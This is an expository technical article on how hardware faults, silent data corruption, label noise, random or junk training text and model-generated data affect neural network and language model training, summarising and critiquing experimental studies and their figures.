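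Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded behaviour more probable instead of keeping a table of values. These methods include the one that compares several attempts at the same question. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies both policy-gradient methods and ordinary Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes make them so.

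Ordinary crashes could train a language model to favour short attempts, even when long ones are more often right, if the training program gave unfinished attempts a reward of zero. If a crash had a 1% chance of happening in any minute, crashes would cut off 1% of one-minute attempts but 26% of half-hour ones. Discarding the unfinished attempts would leave too few long ones to learn from. Saving each attempt's progress and resuming it after a crash would avoid both problems.

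## Hardware errors that corrupt the computation

A defective chip can keep returning wrong numbers without crashing the run or triggering an alarm. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Google estimated that such errors affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 chips in which numerical faults and silent corruption caused 5.5% of the unexpected interruptions. Such counts include only detected errors.

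### How a chip returns a wrong number

Chips store extra check bits beside the data in their memory. If a stored bit flips, the check bits no longer match the data, and the chip can correct the error or at least report it. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that this protection does not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. If these circuits multiply two correct numbers wrongly, the chip stores the wrong product with check bits that match it.

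Some defects leave a point in the circuit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Others delay a signal slightly, so the chip reads the wrong value only at certain voltages or speeds. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects using the design of an NVIDIA chip. A stuck bit in a matrix unit corrupted small patches of the result, always in the same bit, while one in the chip's cache memory corrupted a whole row.

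The harm depends heavily on which bit is wrong. Many training runs use a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction M:

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

Flipping bit j of the exponent, counting from zero, multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For 0.01, the exponent E is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping bit 2 gives 0.16, and flipping the top bit gives about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the value by less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 gives infinity or NaN ("not a number"), a code for an undefined result. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives another NaN.

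### From one machine to all of them

Large training runs divide each batch among many machines that hold the same weights, then average their gradients. Suppose the correct gradient for one weight is 0.01 on each of 1,000 machines, but a flipped bit makes one machine return 655. The average rises to about 0.67, and all the machines take the same wrong step. Their weights still match, so comparing them afterwards would not reveal the error.

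In one run in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, a single faulty machine produced gradients with a length of about a million. After the engineers isolated the machine, training needed a short period of correction. Such machines can be hard to find because hardware faults often look just like software errors, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild*.

A bad gradient can also affect training long after the step that produced it. In the earlier Adam example, a weight's gradient averaged 0.01 and had a root-mean-square of 0.1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a corrupted gradient of 100 raises m to about 10 and √v to about 3.2. The next step is about 32 times the normal size, and the following steps go in the same direction because m shrinks by only a tenth each time. Once m has faded, the weight barely changes, because √v shrinks much more slowly. A thousand steps later, √v is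 still about 1.9, which makes steps about 19 times smaller than normal.

Most runs limit this harm with gradient clipping. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, often 1, the program scales the gradient down to that limit. The corrupted gradient of 100 would shrink to about 1 and hardly change √v. But the program would also divide every other weight's gradient by 100, so the step would lose most of what the unaffected machines had calculated.

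### Faulty machines beside healthy ones

Most experiments simulate hardware faults, because faulty machines are rare and cloud providers repair them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead used 15 faulty machines that had failed a provider's stress tests. Some had passed at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation, so that healthy machines gave identical results and any difference came from the fault.

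The researchers first compared the output of single attention and feed-forward calculations on faulty machines with the correct output. After each calculation, they replaced the faulty machine's result with the correct one so that errors could not build up. Twelve machines made errors in this test. The worst got nearly 3% of attention values wrong, while another made fewer than one error in a hundred trillion values. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches. Some of one machine's values were wrong by trillions of times their correct size, though a relative error can be that large just because the correct value is close to zero.

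The next comparison covered the gradient of a whole training step, with the correct weights restored after each step. The norm of the error was never more than 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient, and on 12 machines it stayed below 2%.

Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate for 2,500 steps in a model with about eight billion weights. The loss was nearly identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from those on the healthy one. One faulty machine made no errors until about step 450, when its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at a similar rate on most of the faulty machines, although some made errors far more often than others. The errors therefore seem to start the drift and training seems to widen it, because a small change in the weights alters every later gradient.

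The researchers conclude that the models were heading for different solutions. But the experiment cannot show where the models would have ended up, because the learning-rate schedule was 100,000 steps long and the first 2,000 only raised the rate to its peak.

They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks. Of the 90 runs on faulty machines, 28 produced models that gave the same answers as the model from the healthy machine. Another 60 produced models with similar accuracy. The models from the remaining two runs scored zero, which is worse than guessing, so they had probably stopped giving valid answers.

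The same machine produced both failures. In one, the loss spiked near the end of training, which left no time to recover. Two other machines had spikes earlier in the same task and recovered. The machine that caused the failures had made few errors in the first comparison, about two in every billion attention values, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. The machine with nearly 3% of its attention values wrong did not ruin any models. A machine's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do.

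### Stability, timing and model size

Members of the same group later pretrained smaller models on 12 faulty machines to find out when errors matter most. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the worst machine's final loss was only 0.17% higher than the healthy machine's. At ten times that rate, training diverged on one machine and ended noticeably worse on several others. The healthy machine had its lowest loss at this high rate, which was also the riskiest rate for the faulty machines.

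When the researchers instead resumed training at the same high learning rate from a healthy checkpoint, saved after the rate had finished rising, the worst loss was only 0.05% higher. This suggests that errors do more harm early in training. It doesn't establish a critical period, because the machines stayed faulty until the end and the researchers couldn't see whether the harm outlasted the fault. With other settings, late errors caused spikes on many machines and raised the worst final loss by 1.2%, even though training on the healthy machine was smooth.

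One machine made no errors with the standard model but produced NaNs with one that had wider layers, possibly because larger models use the defective circuits more heavily. Skipping the steps that contained NaNs did not save the run, because the other gradients were also growing out of control.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Researchers cannot choose which number a real faulty machine gets wrong. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single chip. Most tests trained the smallest model for 1,000 steps. Without faults, its loss after those steps was 4.30.

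Only bit flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips that changed a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaNs. Even where the loss stayed normal, the weights drifted from those of the fault-free run.

The effect of a fault also depended on whether it occurred in the forward pass, which calculates the network's output, or the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused a brief spike in the loss, but almost all lasting increases came from faults in the backward pass. These faults raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. In some runs it became infinite, and clipping then multiplied every gradient by zero, so the optimizer updated the weights using only its running averages from earlier steps. Without clipping, Adam's v (its running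 average of squared gradients) became infinite and learning stopped.

Frequent faults did far more harm than rare ones. The final loss was 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, it was the same as without faults. Tyagi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 7,664 training runs, but found that faults in critical circuits could make training diverge even at moderate rates.

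*TrainSDC* found that some forward faults also do lasting harm. In attention, the network compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens to score how much information to take from each. Corrupting the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to some of the largest increases by the end. The network converts the scores into shares between 0 and 1, so an enormous score no longer stands out, but it still directs attention to the wrong tokens. Most other forward faults raised the loss more at first, but the effect soon faded. The faults tested were severe, with four flipped bits in each of 100,000 values, which may be why forward faults mattered more in this study than in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests.

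### Repeating a corrupted step

Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector based on how much the weights change at each step. A corrupted gradient makes this change jump before the loss rises. The detector raises an alarm if

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here Rₜ is the root-mean-square change in the group of weights that changes most, μ is the average difference between successive values of R early in training, and ΔG is the latest rise in the gradient's length. With the sensitivity α set to 0.05, the threshold is 20μ when ΔG is 1, and 2μ when ΔG is 100. After an alarm, the program repeats the step.

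They tested it over 10,000 steps, with a fault about once every 100 steps. The final losses were:

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the models finished with a loss that fault-free models had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The faults seem to have only delayed training, but the researchers did not continue without faults to see whether the models would catch up. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

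These results come from favourable conditions. The faults affected only the two most sensitive calculations and caused large errors, and the researchers switched the faults off while repeating a step. Real faults may also occur in other calculations. When Ma and colleagues used a checksum to check matrix multiplications on their faulty machines, it regularly flagged errors on only one machine, possibly because many of the faults lay outside matrix multiplication.

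*TrainSDC*, which presents a competing method, tested the same detector on two other models. With ten corrupted values at a time, about 60% of the increase in final loss remained even with the detector, which slowed training by 11% to 12%. The detector worked much better with 100,000 corrupted values, where it prevented divergence.

One part of the competing method makes bit flips less dangerous by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. While the gradients are scaled up, more of their important exponent bits are already 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than enlarge it. With ten corrupted values at a time, this step alone removed at least 95% of the increase in final loss. Most of the lasting harm from these small faults therefore came from enlarged gradients, as Altenbernd and colleagues' results would suggest.

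### Similar loss, different weights

Two models with different weights can behave identically until their weights are damaged. In the earlier two-weight network, weights of 1.5 and 1.5 give the same output as weights of 1 and 2 for every input. But after the first weight is deleted, an input of 2 gives an output of 3 with the first pair of weights and 4 with the second.

On a mathematics test, the model fine-tuned on one faulty machine scored almost the same as the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine (37.19% and 37.22%), but they gave different answers to 35% of the questions. Much of this difference may be ordinary variation, because shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers.

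Ma and colleagues conclude that hardware errors changed no more answers than reshuffling did. Excluding the two ruined models, this is true for five of the six tasks. On the sixth, science questions, reshuffling changed 14.6% of answers, and six faulty machines changed more, one of them 21.5%. Each task had only one reshuffled run, so it is unclear whether this difference is meaningful.

*TrainSDC* directly compared the predictions of models trained with and without faults. For one model, small faults raised the final loss by about 0.02, and the two versions predicted the same next token at 94% of positions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two fault-free runs with different random seeds would agree.

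Much less is known about pretraining. Ma and colleagues compared their pretrained models only by loss, gradients and weights, so they could not tell whether the models would answer questions differently. They also did not test whether hardware errors affect open-ended writing, refusals of harmful requests or the damage caused by later quantization. Models with the same loss can differ in these respects, as the experiments on fragility showed for quantization.

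A randomly flipped bit is unrelated to the meaning of the training text, so it is unlikely to teach a model any particular unwanted behaviour. A permanent defect is more worrying because its errors recur. A network might adapt to them, as it would to a missing connection, and then perform worse on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues do not report testing the same trained model on both faulty and healthy machines, which could reveal this effect.

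## Random errors in the training data

A wrong label usually stays in the data set, so a network trains on the same mistake each time it goes through the examples, unlike a one-off error in a chip. Networks can still tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random, partly because the correct label can remain the most common one.

### When the best answer stays the same

Label noise may be uniform (the symmetric kind described earlier), class-dependent (for example, annotators label huskies as wolves), or example-dependent (for example, they make that mistake only for huskies in snow).

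Suppose there are K classes and a share ε of the labels is wrong. With uniform noise, the true class keeps a share of 1 − ε and each of the K − 1 wrong classes gets ε/(K − 1). The true class is therefore the most common label as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1)

which simplifies to ε < (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, the limit is 90%. If 80% of the labels are wrong, a cat photograph has the label "cat" with probability 0.20 and each other label with probability 0.8/9, or about 0.089. A network that always picks the most probable label would still be right about every cat.

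If all the errors go to one wrong class, the result is reversed. At the same error rate, 80% of the cats are labeled "dog" and 20% are labeled "cat", so the answer that best fits the labels is "dog". The true class remains the most common label only if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested both kinds of error on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on new pictures was as follows:

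| Wrong labels | Errors spread evenly | Errors all in one wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

Label errors that all went to one wrong class did about as much harm as errors spread evenly across the wrong classes, until half of the labels were wrong. At that point, the wrong label is as common as the true one if all the errors go to one class, but the true label is still clearly the most common if they are spread evenly.

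With example-dependent noise, the overall error rate can be misleading because the limit applies to each kind of picture separately. A data set with only 2% wrong labels can still have the wrong label on every picture of a husky in snow. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well with artificial label noise but much worse with realistic, example-dependent errors.

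### Memorizing wrong labels

The arithmetic applies when a network learns how often each label goes with each kind of picture, but a large network can also memorize every picture's label. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave all the training pictures in CIFAR-10 random labels, which left no pattern to learn. A network with 1.6 million weights still reproduced all 50,000 labels, but it scored 9.8% on new pictures, about the same as guessing.

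When only some of the labels were random, networks also fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than their network had.

Memorization usually comes late in training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share. One reason is that correctly labelled images of cats all push the weights in similar directions, while each wrong label pushes them in a different direction. Peng and Jin measured how closely these pushes, or gradients, align at the start of training, on a scale where 1 means that two gradients point the same way and 0 means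 that they are unrelated. The average was 0.52 between gradients from correct examples and 0.001 between gradients from corrupted ones. According to mathematical results in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns in the data first and memorize noise late.

Engineers can limit the harm by stopping training early, before the network has memorized many errors. The harm may also be confined to the network's last layers. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes evidence that only these layers memorize wrong labels, while earlier layers keep general features that the noise hardly affects. This would explain why training on random labels can be useful. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on random labels and then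 on new pictures with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, but in other cases it hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

### More data for the same result

Even without memorization, a network needs more examples when the labels are noisy. Suppose again that 80% of the labels are wrong. Among ten similar cat photographs, about two will be labeled "cat", and another label can easily be as common by chance. Among 1,000, about 200 will be labeled "cat" and about 89 will have each of the nine other labels, so another label will almost never be as common by chance.

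In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labelled examples and added others with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still identified about 91% of new handwritten digits correctly, while a single-layer network identified only 40%. About 11 in every 101 labels were correct, including those right by chance, so the error rate was 89%, just under the 90% expected if every label were random.

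To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The whole data set therefore had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct examples did more harm than gaining wrong ones.

Larger batches also help, because the gradients of randomly corrupted examples point in random directions and partly cancel. Peng and Jin doubled a batch from four examples to eight, with half of the examples corrupted. The combined gradient of the correct examples became 88% longer, while that of the corrupted examples became only 45% longer.

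Peng and Jin also tested ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With half of the labels wrong and no extra training, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1%. In smaller selections with 10 and 100 classes, it fell by 12 and 19 percentage points respectively. They attribute the smaller drop on the full collection to its large amount of correct data. But the smaller selections also had fewer classes, and Peng and Jin changed the batch size in some of the noisy runs on them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

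### Language models and image generators

Noise can lower a model's confidence in the best answer without changing which answer is best. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If only 20% of cat images are labeled "cat", a classifier should therefore learn to give "cat" a probability of 0.20 for those images, even though it still picks the right class.

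This effect explains most of what Peng and Jin found in GPT-2. They left the input text intact but replaced half of the tokens the model had to predict with random ones. The model still saw as many correct targets as in normal training. Its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They call this increase modest, but it doubles the perplexity from about 18 to 36.

If half of the targets are random, a model's best strategy is to halve the probability of every genuine continuation and spread the rest over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, which is close to the measured increase of 0.72. The model therefore seems to have learned the language about as well as usual, but also to have learned that the next token is random half the time. That was true of its training data but isn't true of normal text, so the increase reflects unwanted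 learning more than lost capability.

Peng and Jin contrast language models with diffusion models, which generate a picture of a requested class by gradually removing noise. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the share of generated pictures that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 94% to 41%, though the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Peng and Jin conclude that diffusion models are fragile because a class label contains little information compared with a whole picture.

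A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that a generator is meant to reproduce the variety in its training data, including the errors. Half of the pictures labelled "cat" were not cats, so a generator that learned the data perfectly would produce a cat only about half the time when asked for one, and the score would drop to about 47%. A classifier avoids this problem because it reports only the most probable class. With 100 classes, however, the score fell from 65% to 17%, well below the 33% expected from this effect alone, so the noise must have done further damage in that case.

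The same reasoning applies to language models. If the corrupted GPT-2 sampled each token from its own probabilities, about half of its tokens would be nonsense. Part of the contrast between the two kinds of model therefore comes from measuring them differently.

Peng and Jin also replaced half of the target texts in translation and summarization with the poor output of a partly trained model. The loss rose by 32% for translation and 18% for summarization. They attribute the smaller rise in summarization to its longer inputs, which give the model more information, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

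### Random tokens in pretraining

Text from the web contains random stretches, some of them from pages that a program decoded wrongly. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to the training text of models the size of GPT-2. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%. The increase was smaller still when they compared models that had seen the same amount of clean text, so part of the harm was that the noise delayed learning from clean text.

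In Peng and Jin's experiments, by comparison, making 9% of the targets random raised the loss by about 4%. The difference probably comes from where the noise occurs. Ru and colleagues added gibberish as separate text, so a model can recognize it from the preceding tokens and assign equal probability to every token there without changing its predictions for normal text. Peng and Jin's errors appeared in the middle of normal text, so a model couldn't tell from the preceding tokens that an error was coming.

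Loss may also understate the harm. Ru and colleagues trained another model with 5% noise from a narrow range of the vocabulary. It had a lower loss on clean text than the model with evenly spread noise, but simple classifiers trained on its internal signals were less accurate on average (69.8%, compared with 71.1% for the evenly spread noise). The difference disappeared with a slightly larger classifier, so this is weak evidence of harm.

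Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that random tokens can also make training fail completely (*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*). They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights on part of the data for Meta's Llama 4. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds for up to 20,000 steps, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged. Whether a noisy run diverged depended largely on chance. In one example, four runs with 1.3 billion weights and 15% noise differed only in their seed, and two of them diverged.

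When a model with 540 million weights was trained on data with 55% noise, runs diverged more often if the random tokens came from a small set, such as five tokens, than if they came from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Real noise often draws on a narrow set too, since long computer-generated codes may use only digits and a few letters. The choice of five tokens hardly mattered, even though some sets contained tokens that never appeared in the clean text and others contained tokens that each appeared about 12 million times.

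Inserting noise between the original tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them, even though insertion keeps all of the original text. To make 55% of a text noise, insertion adds 122 random tokens for every 100 original ones, while overwriting replaces 55 of every 100. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why inserting noise, or drawing it from a small set of tokens, is worse.

More noise made divergence more likely at every model size. Larger models were more vulnerable, mostly because they had more layers. Making the layers four times as wide, which raised the number of weights from 542 million to 3.4 billion, had a limited effect. But a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in three runs out of 20 when only 5% of its tokens were noise. Mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as ordinary ones.

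These results are compatible with those of Ru and colleagues, who mostly drew noise from the whole vocabulary, never used more than 20% noise, and trained models with only 124 million weights.

### Telling noisy data from a high learning rate

An engineer whose run diverges needs to know whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the attention scores. For each pair of tokens, the score is

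z = (q · k)/√d

where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of values in each. When one score far exceeds the others, a single token gets nearly all the attention.

The researchers recorded the largest score at step 1,000. With clean data and high learning rates, runs began to diverge in settings where this score exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data and a lower learning rate, the threshold was about 1,800, and the scores stayed below 4,000 even in settings where all 20 runs diverged. Both thresholds held across model sizes. Raising the learning rate also made the weights larger overall, but adding noise did not.

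If a run diverges after its largest score has peaked between 1,800 and 4,000, noisy data is the more likely cause. These numbers will not apply to every run. Earlier work on high learning rates put the threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of a longer schedule. Some runs above the threshold remained stable, so exceeding it shows only that a setting is risky.

The scores grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. This suggests using QK-layernorm, which rescales both to a standard size before the network compares them. With QK-layernorm, no run diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 had diverged without it.

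Noisy data still harms a model when divergence is prevented. Among the runs that stayed stable, the loss on clean tokens rose with the amount of noise, and cleaning the data gave the best results. The study reports no further training of these models on clean text, which would show whether the noise had only slowed their learning or done lasting harm.

### Wrong answers and misspelt questions

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so there is less correct data to outweigh the errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared how three kinds of noise affect GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (seven billion). The tasks were judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples, either by replacing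 the correct answer with a wrong one or by adding spelling or grammar mistakes to the input and leaving the answer unchanged.

The table gives the scores on clean tests after training with 40% noise. Reviews are scored by accuracy and the other tasks by overlap with the correct text, all out of 100.

| Task and model | Clean training | Wrong answers | Spelling mistakes | Grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
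| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

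Wrong answers did the most harm in every row. In the review results, Qwen2 did little better than guessing when 40% of the labels were wrong, even though there were only two classes and the correct label was still the more common one.

The comparison is uneven because a wrong answer replaces the whole target, while the spelling noise changed only about one word in ten of the input. Some results are also erratic. Llama-2's score on questions was 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, and its score on reviews was higher with 30% wrong answers than with none. The researchers repeated only a few runs with new seeds, so gains of one or two points from spelling or grammar mistakes may be due to chance.

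Noise mostly changed the layers that held the most information about the task, usually the later ones. This agrees with the evidence that image classifiers memorize wrong labels in their last layers. A model's internal signals shifted even where its answer stayed the same, so the noise changed the model more than its test scores show.

### Noise that engineers add on purpose

Engineers often add noise during training to make memorization harder, which is a form of regularization. The one-weight network shows how noise in the input can do this. Suppose a random number n, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², is added to the input x at every step. The average loss is then

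(wx − y)² + σ²w²

where y is the target. The second term penalizes large weights. With an input of 2, a target of 6 and σ = 0.2, the best weight falls from 3 to 2.97, which hardly matters. With σ = 1 it falls to 2.4, and the output is 4.8 instead of 6. This network has nothing to gain, because it has no spare weights that could memorize errors. In a large network, memorizing odd examples often takes large weights, so a mild penalty can improve the answers to new ones.

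At each training step, dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal signals to zero. This repeatedly disrupts the exact combination of units that a memorized label may depend on, but a pattern common to many examples can reach the output through several sets of units. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, whereas the noise in the verb simulations stayed on during the test.

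Regularization makes memorization harder but doesn't prevent it. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* found that it could hinder memorization while preserving what networks learned from real data. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, it matched about 90% of those labels with regularization, compared with 95% without it. On real CIFAR-10 labels, randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks can fit their training data perfectly and do well on new examples, even without regularization.

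Training on noisy instructions may also help a language model handle users' badly written prompts. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelt words in the instructions of up to 122,806 training examples, but left the answers correct. On reasoning tasks with every instruction garbled, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.6% after fine-tuning on clean instructions and 54.8% after fine-tuning with half of the instructions garbled. It had scored 54.9% before any fine-tuning, so the noise mainly prevented a loss that clean fine-tuning would have caused.

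The benefit on normal instructions is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% on the same reasoning tasks after clean fine-tuning, 62.7% when half of its training instructions were garbled, and 66.2% when all of them were. If the noise caused the improvement, scores would probably rise more steadily as more instructions were garbled.

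## Training data that is wrong in a consistent way

Random errors largely cancel, but a network learns errors that follow a pattern, as the one-weight network did when every target was 8. The pattern can be rare, as it was with the mislabelled huskies in snow. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 answers about refunds, and 100 of them give the refund time as 90 days instead of the correct 30. If the 100 mistakes are scattered at random, the model learns to say "30 days" with a probability of about 99%. If they are the answers to all the customers who mention living in Norway, the model learns to tell those customers 90 days, while still giving everyone else the correct answer. It would score 99% on a test that used a random sample of customers.

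### Popular short posts

Much social media text is short and designed to catch attention, but not false. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further pretraining on such text would harm four finished language models.

The researchers started with a million posts from Twitter (now X). Their junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained each model on one set or a mixture of both, going through the data three times, and then briefly fine-tuned it on instructions.

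The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for answering school science questions with a chain of thought and for finding and combining information in long texts.

| Model | Science: original | Science: control | Science: junk | Long texts: original | Long texts: control | Long texts: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
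| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |

Every model did worse after training on junk posts than on control posts, but the losses were large only in Llama 3 and the smallest Qwen model. Llama 3 did worse as the share of junk rose. Its science score was 71.2 at 20% junk, 69.3 at 50% and 64.1 at 80%.

The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, using another language model to classify each post by its content. This junk did less harm. Llama 3 scored 67.7 on science after training on it, compared with 76.6 after training on good posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed the difference.

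After training on popular short posts, Llama 3 got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong. In about 75% of these cases, it answered without any reasoning (a second count in the paper gives 84%). Xing and colleagues call this thought-skipping, a term that also covers reasoning without a plan and leaving out planned steps. Short text alone does not explain these failures, because a model trained on short posts chosen without regard to popularity got 402 questions wrong and answered without any reasoning in only 30% of those cases.

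Two results suggest that Llama 3 lost some skill, in addition to any unwanted habit it learned of answering briefly. Even when it did not have to write out its reasoning, it scored lower on the same questions after junk posts than after control posts, 41.6 compared with 46.2. When the researchers had it criticize and revise its own answers, it skipped less reasoning but made even more mistakes. Criticism from a stronger model helped a great deal, but that model also pointed out factual and logical errors, so it may have supplied the ability that Llama 3 lacked.

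Retraining repaired only part of the harm. The researchers gave the junk-trained Llama 3 up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. In other runs, they gave it up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text before the instructions. The best results were still worse than the original model's, but the gap shrank from about 20 points to 17.3 on science, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on a test of harmful requests.

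The model's failure to recover fully is weaker evidence of a lasting deficit than it seems, because ordinary web text also harmed the original model. In a control experiment, training on web text alone lowered Llama 3's science score from 77.2 to 66.6, so more of the same text was unlikely to bring a damaged model back to 77.2. A fairer comparison would give the undamaged model the same retraining. The control experiment also suggests that continued training itself caused about half of the 20-point fall in science after junk training. The junk's effect is clearer on long texts, where the model lost 3.6 points after training on web text and 22.9 after training on junk.

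The least certain results concern personality. Xing and colleagues used a multiple-choice test that scores traits such as psychopathy from a model's responses to described situations. Llama 3's psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after training on control posts and 75.7 after training on junk. But a mixture with half junk gave 29.4, lower than the control posts alone, and Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 2.6. The researchers defend the test on the grounds that models make decisions in it rather than describe themselves. But a score that jumps from 2 to 40 after training on long, unpopular posts is poor evidence of a stable character. The junk posts had a more negative tone than the control posts, so the model may have picked up some of that tone.

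### Text written by other models

Language models now write part of the text on the web, so new models train partly on the output of older ones. This can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by training each generation of a model on text from the previous one. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events disappeared from the output and that the defects were irreversible. Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse* reports that nearly all of the study's retrained language models tended to repeat phrases.

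One of their test models was OPT-125m, a small language model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three causes they identified: a sample never represents its source perfectly, a model may be unable to represent the source exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model allows.

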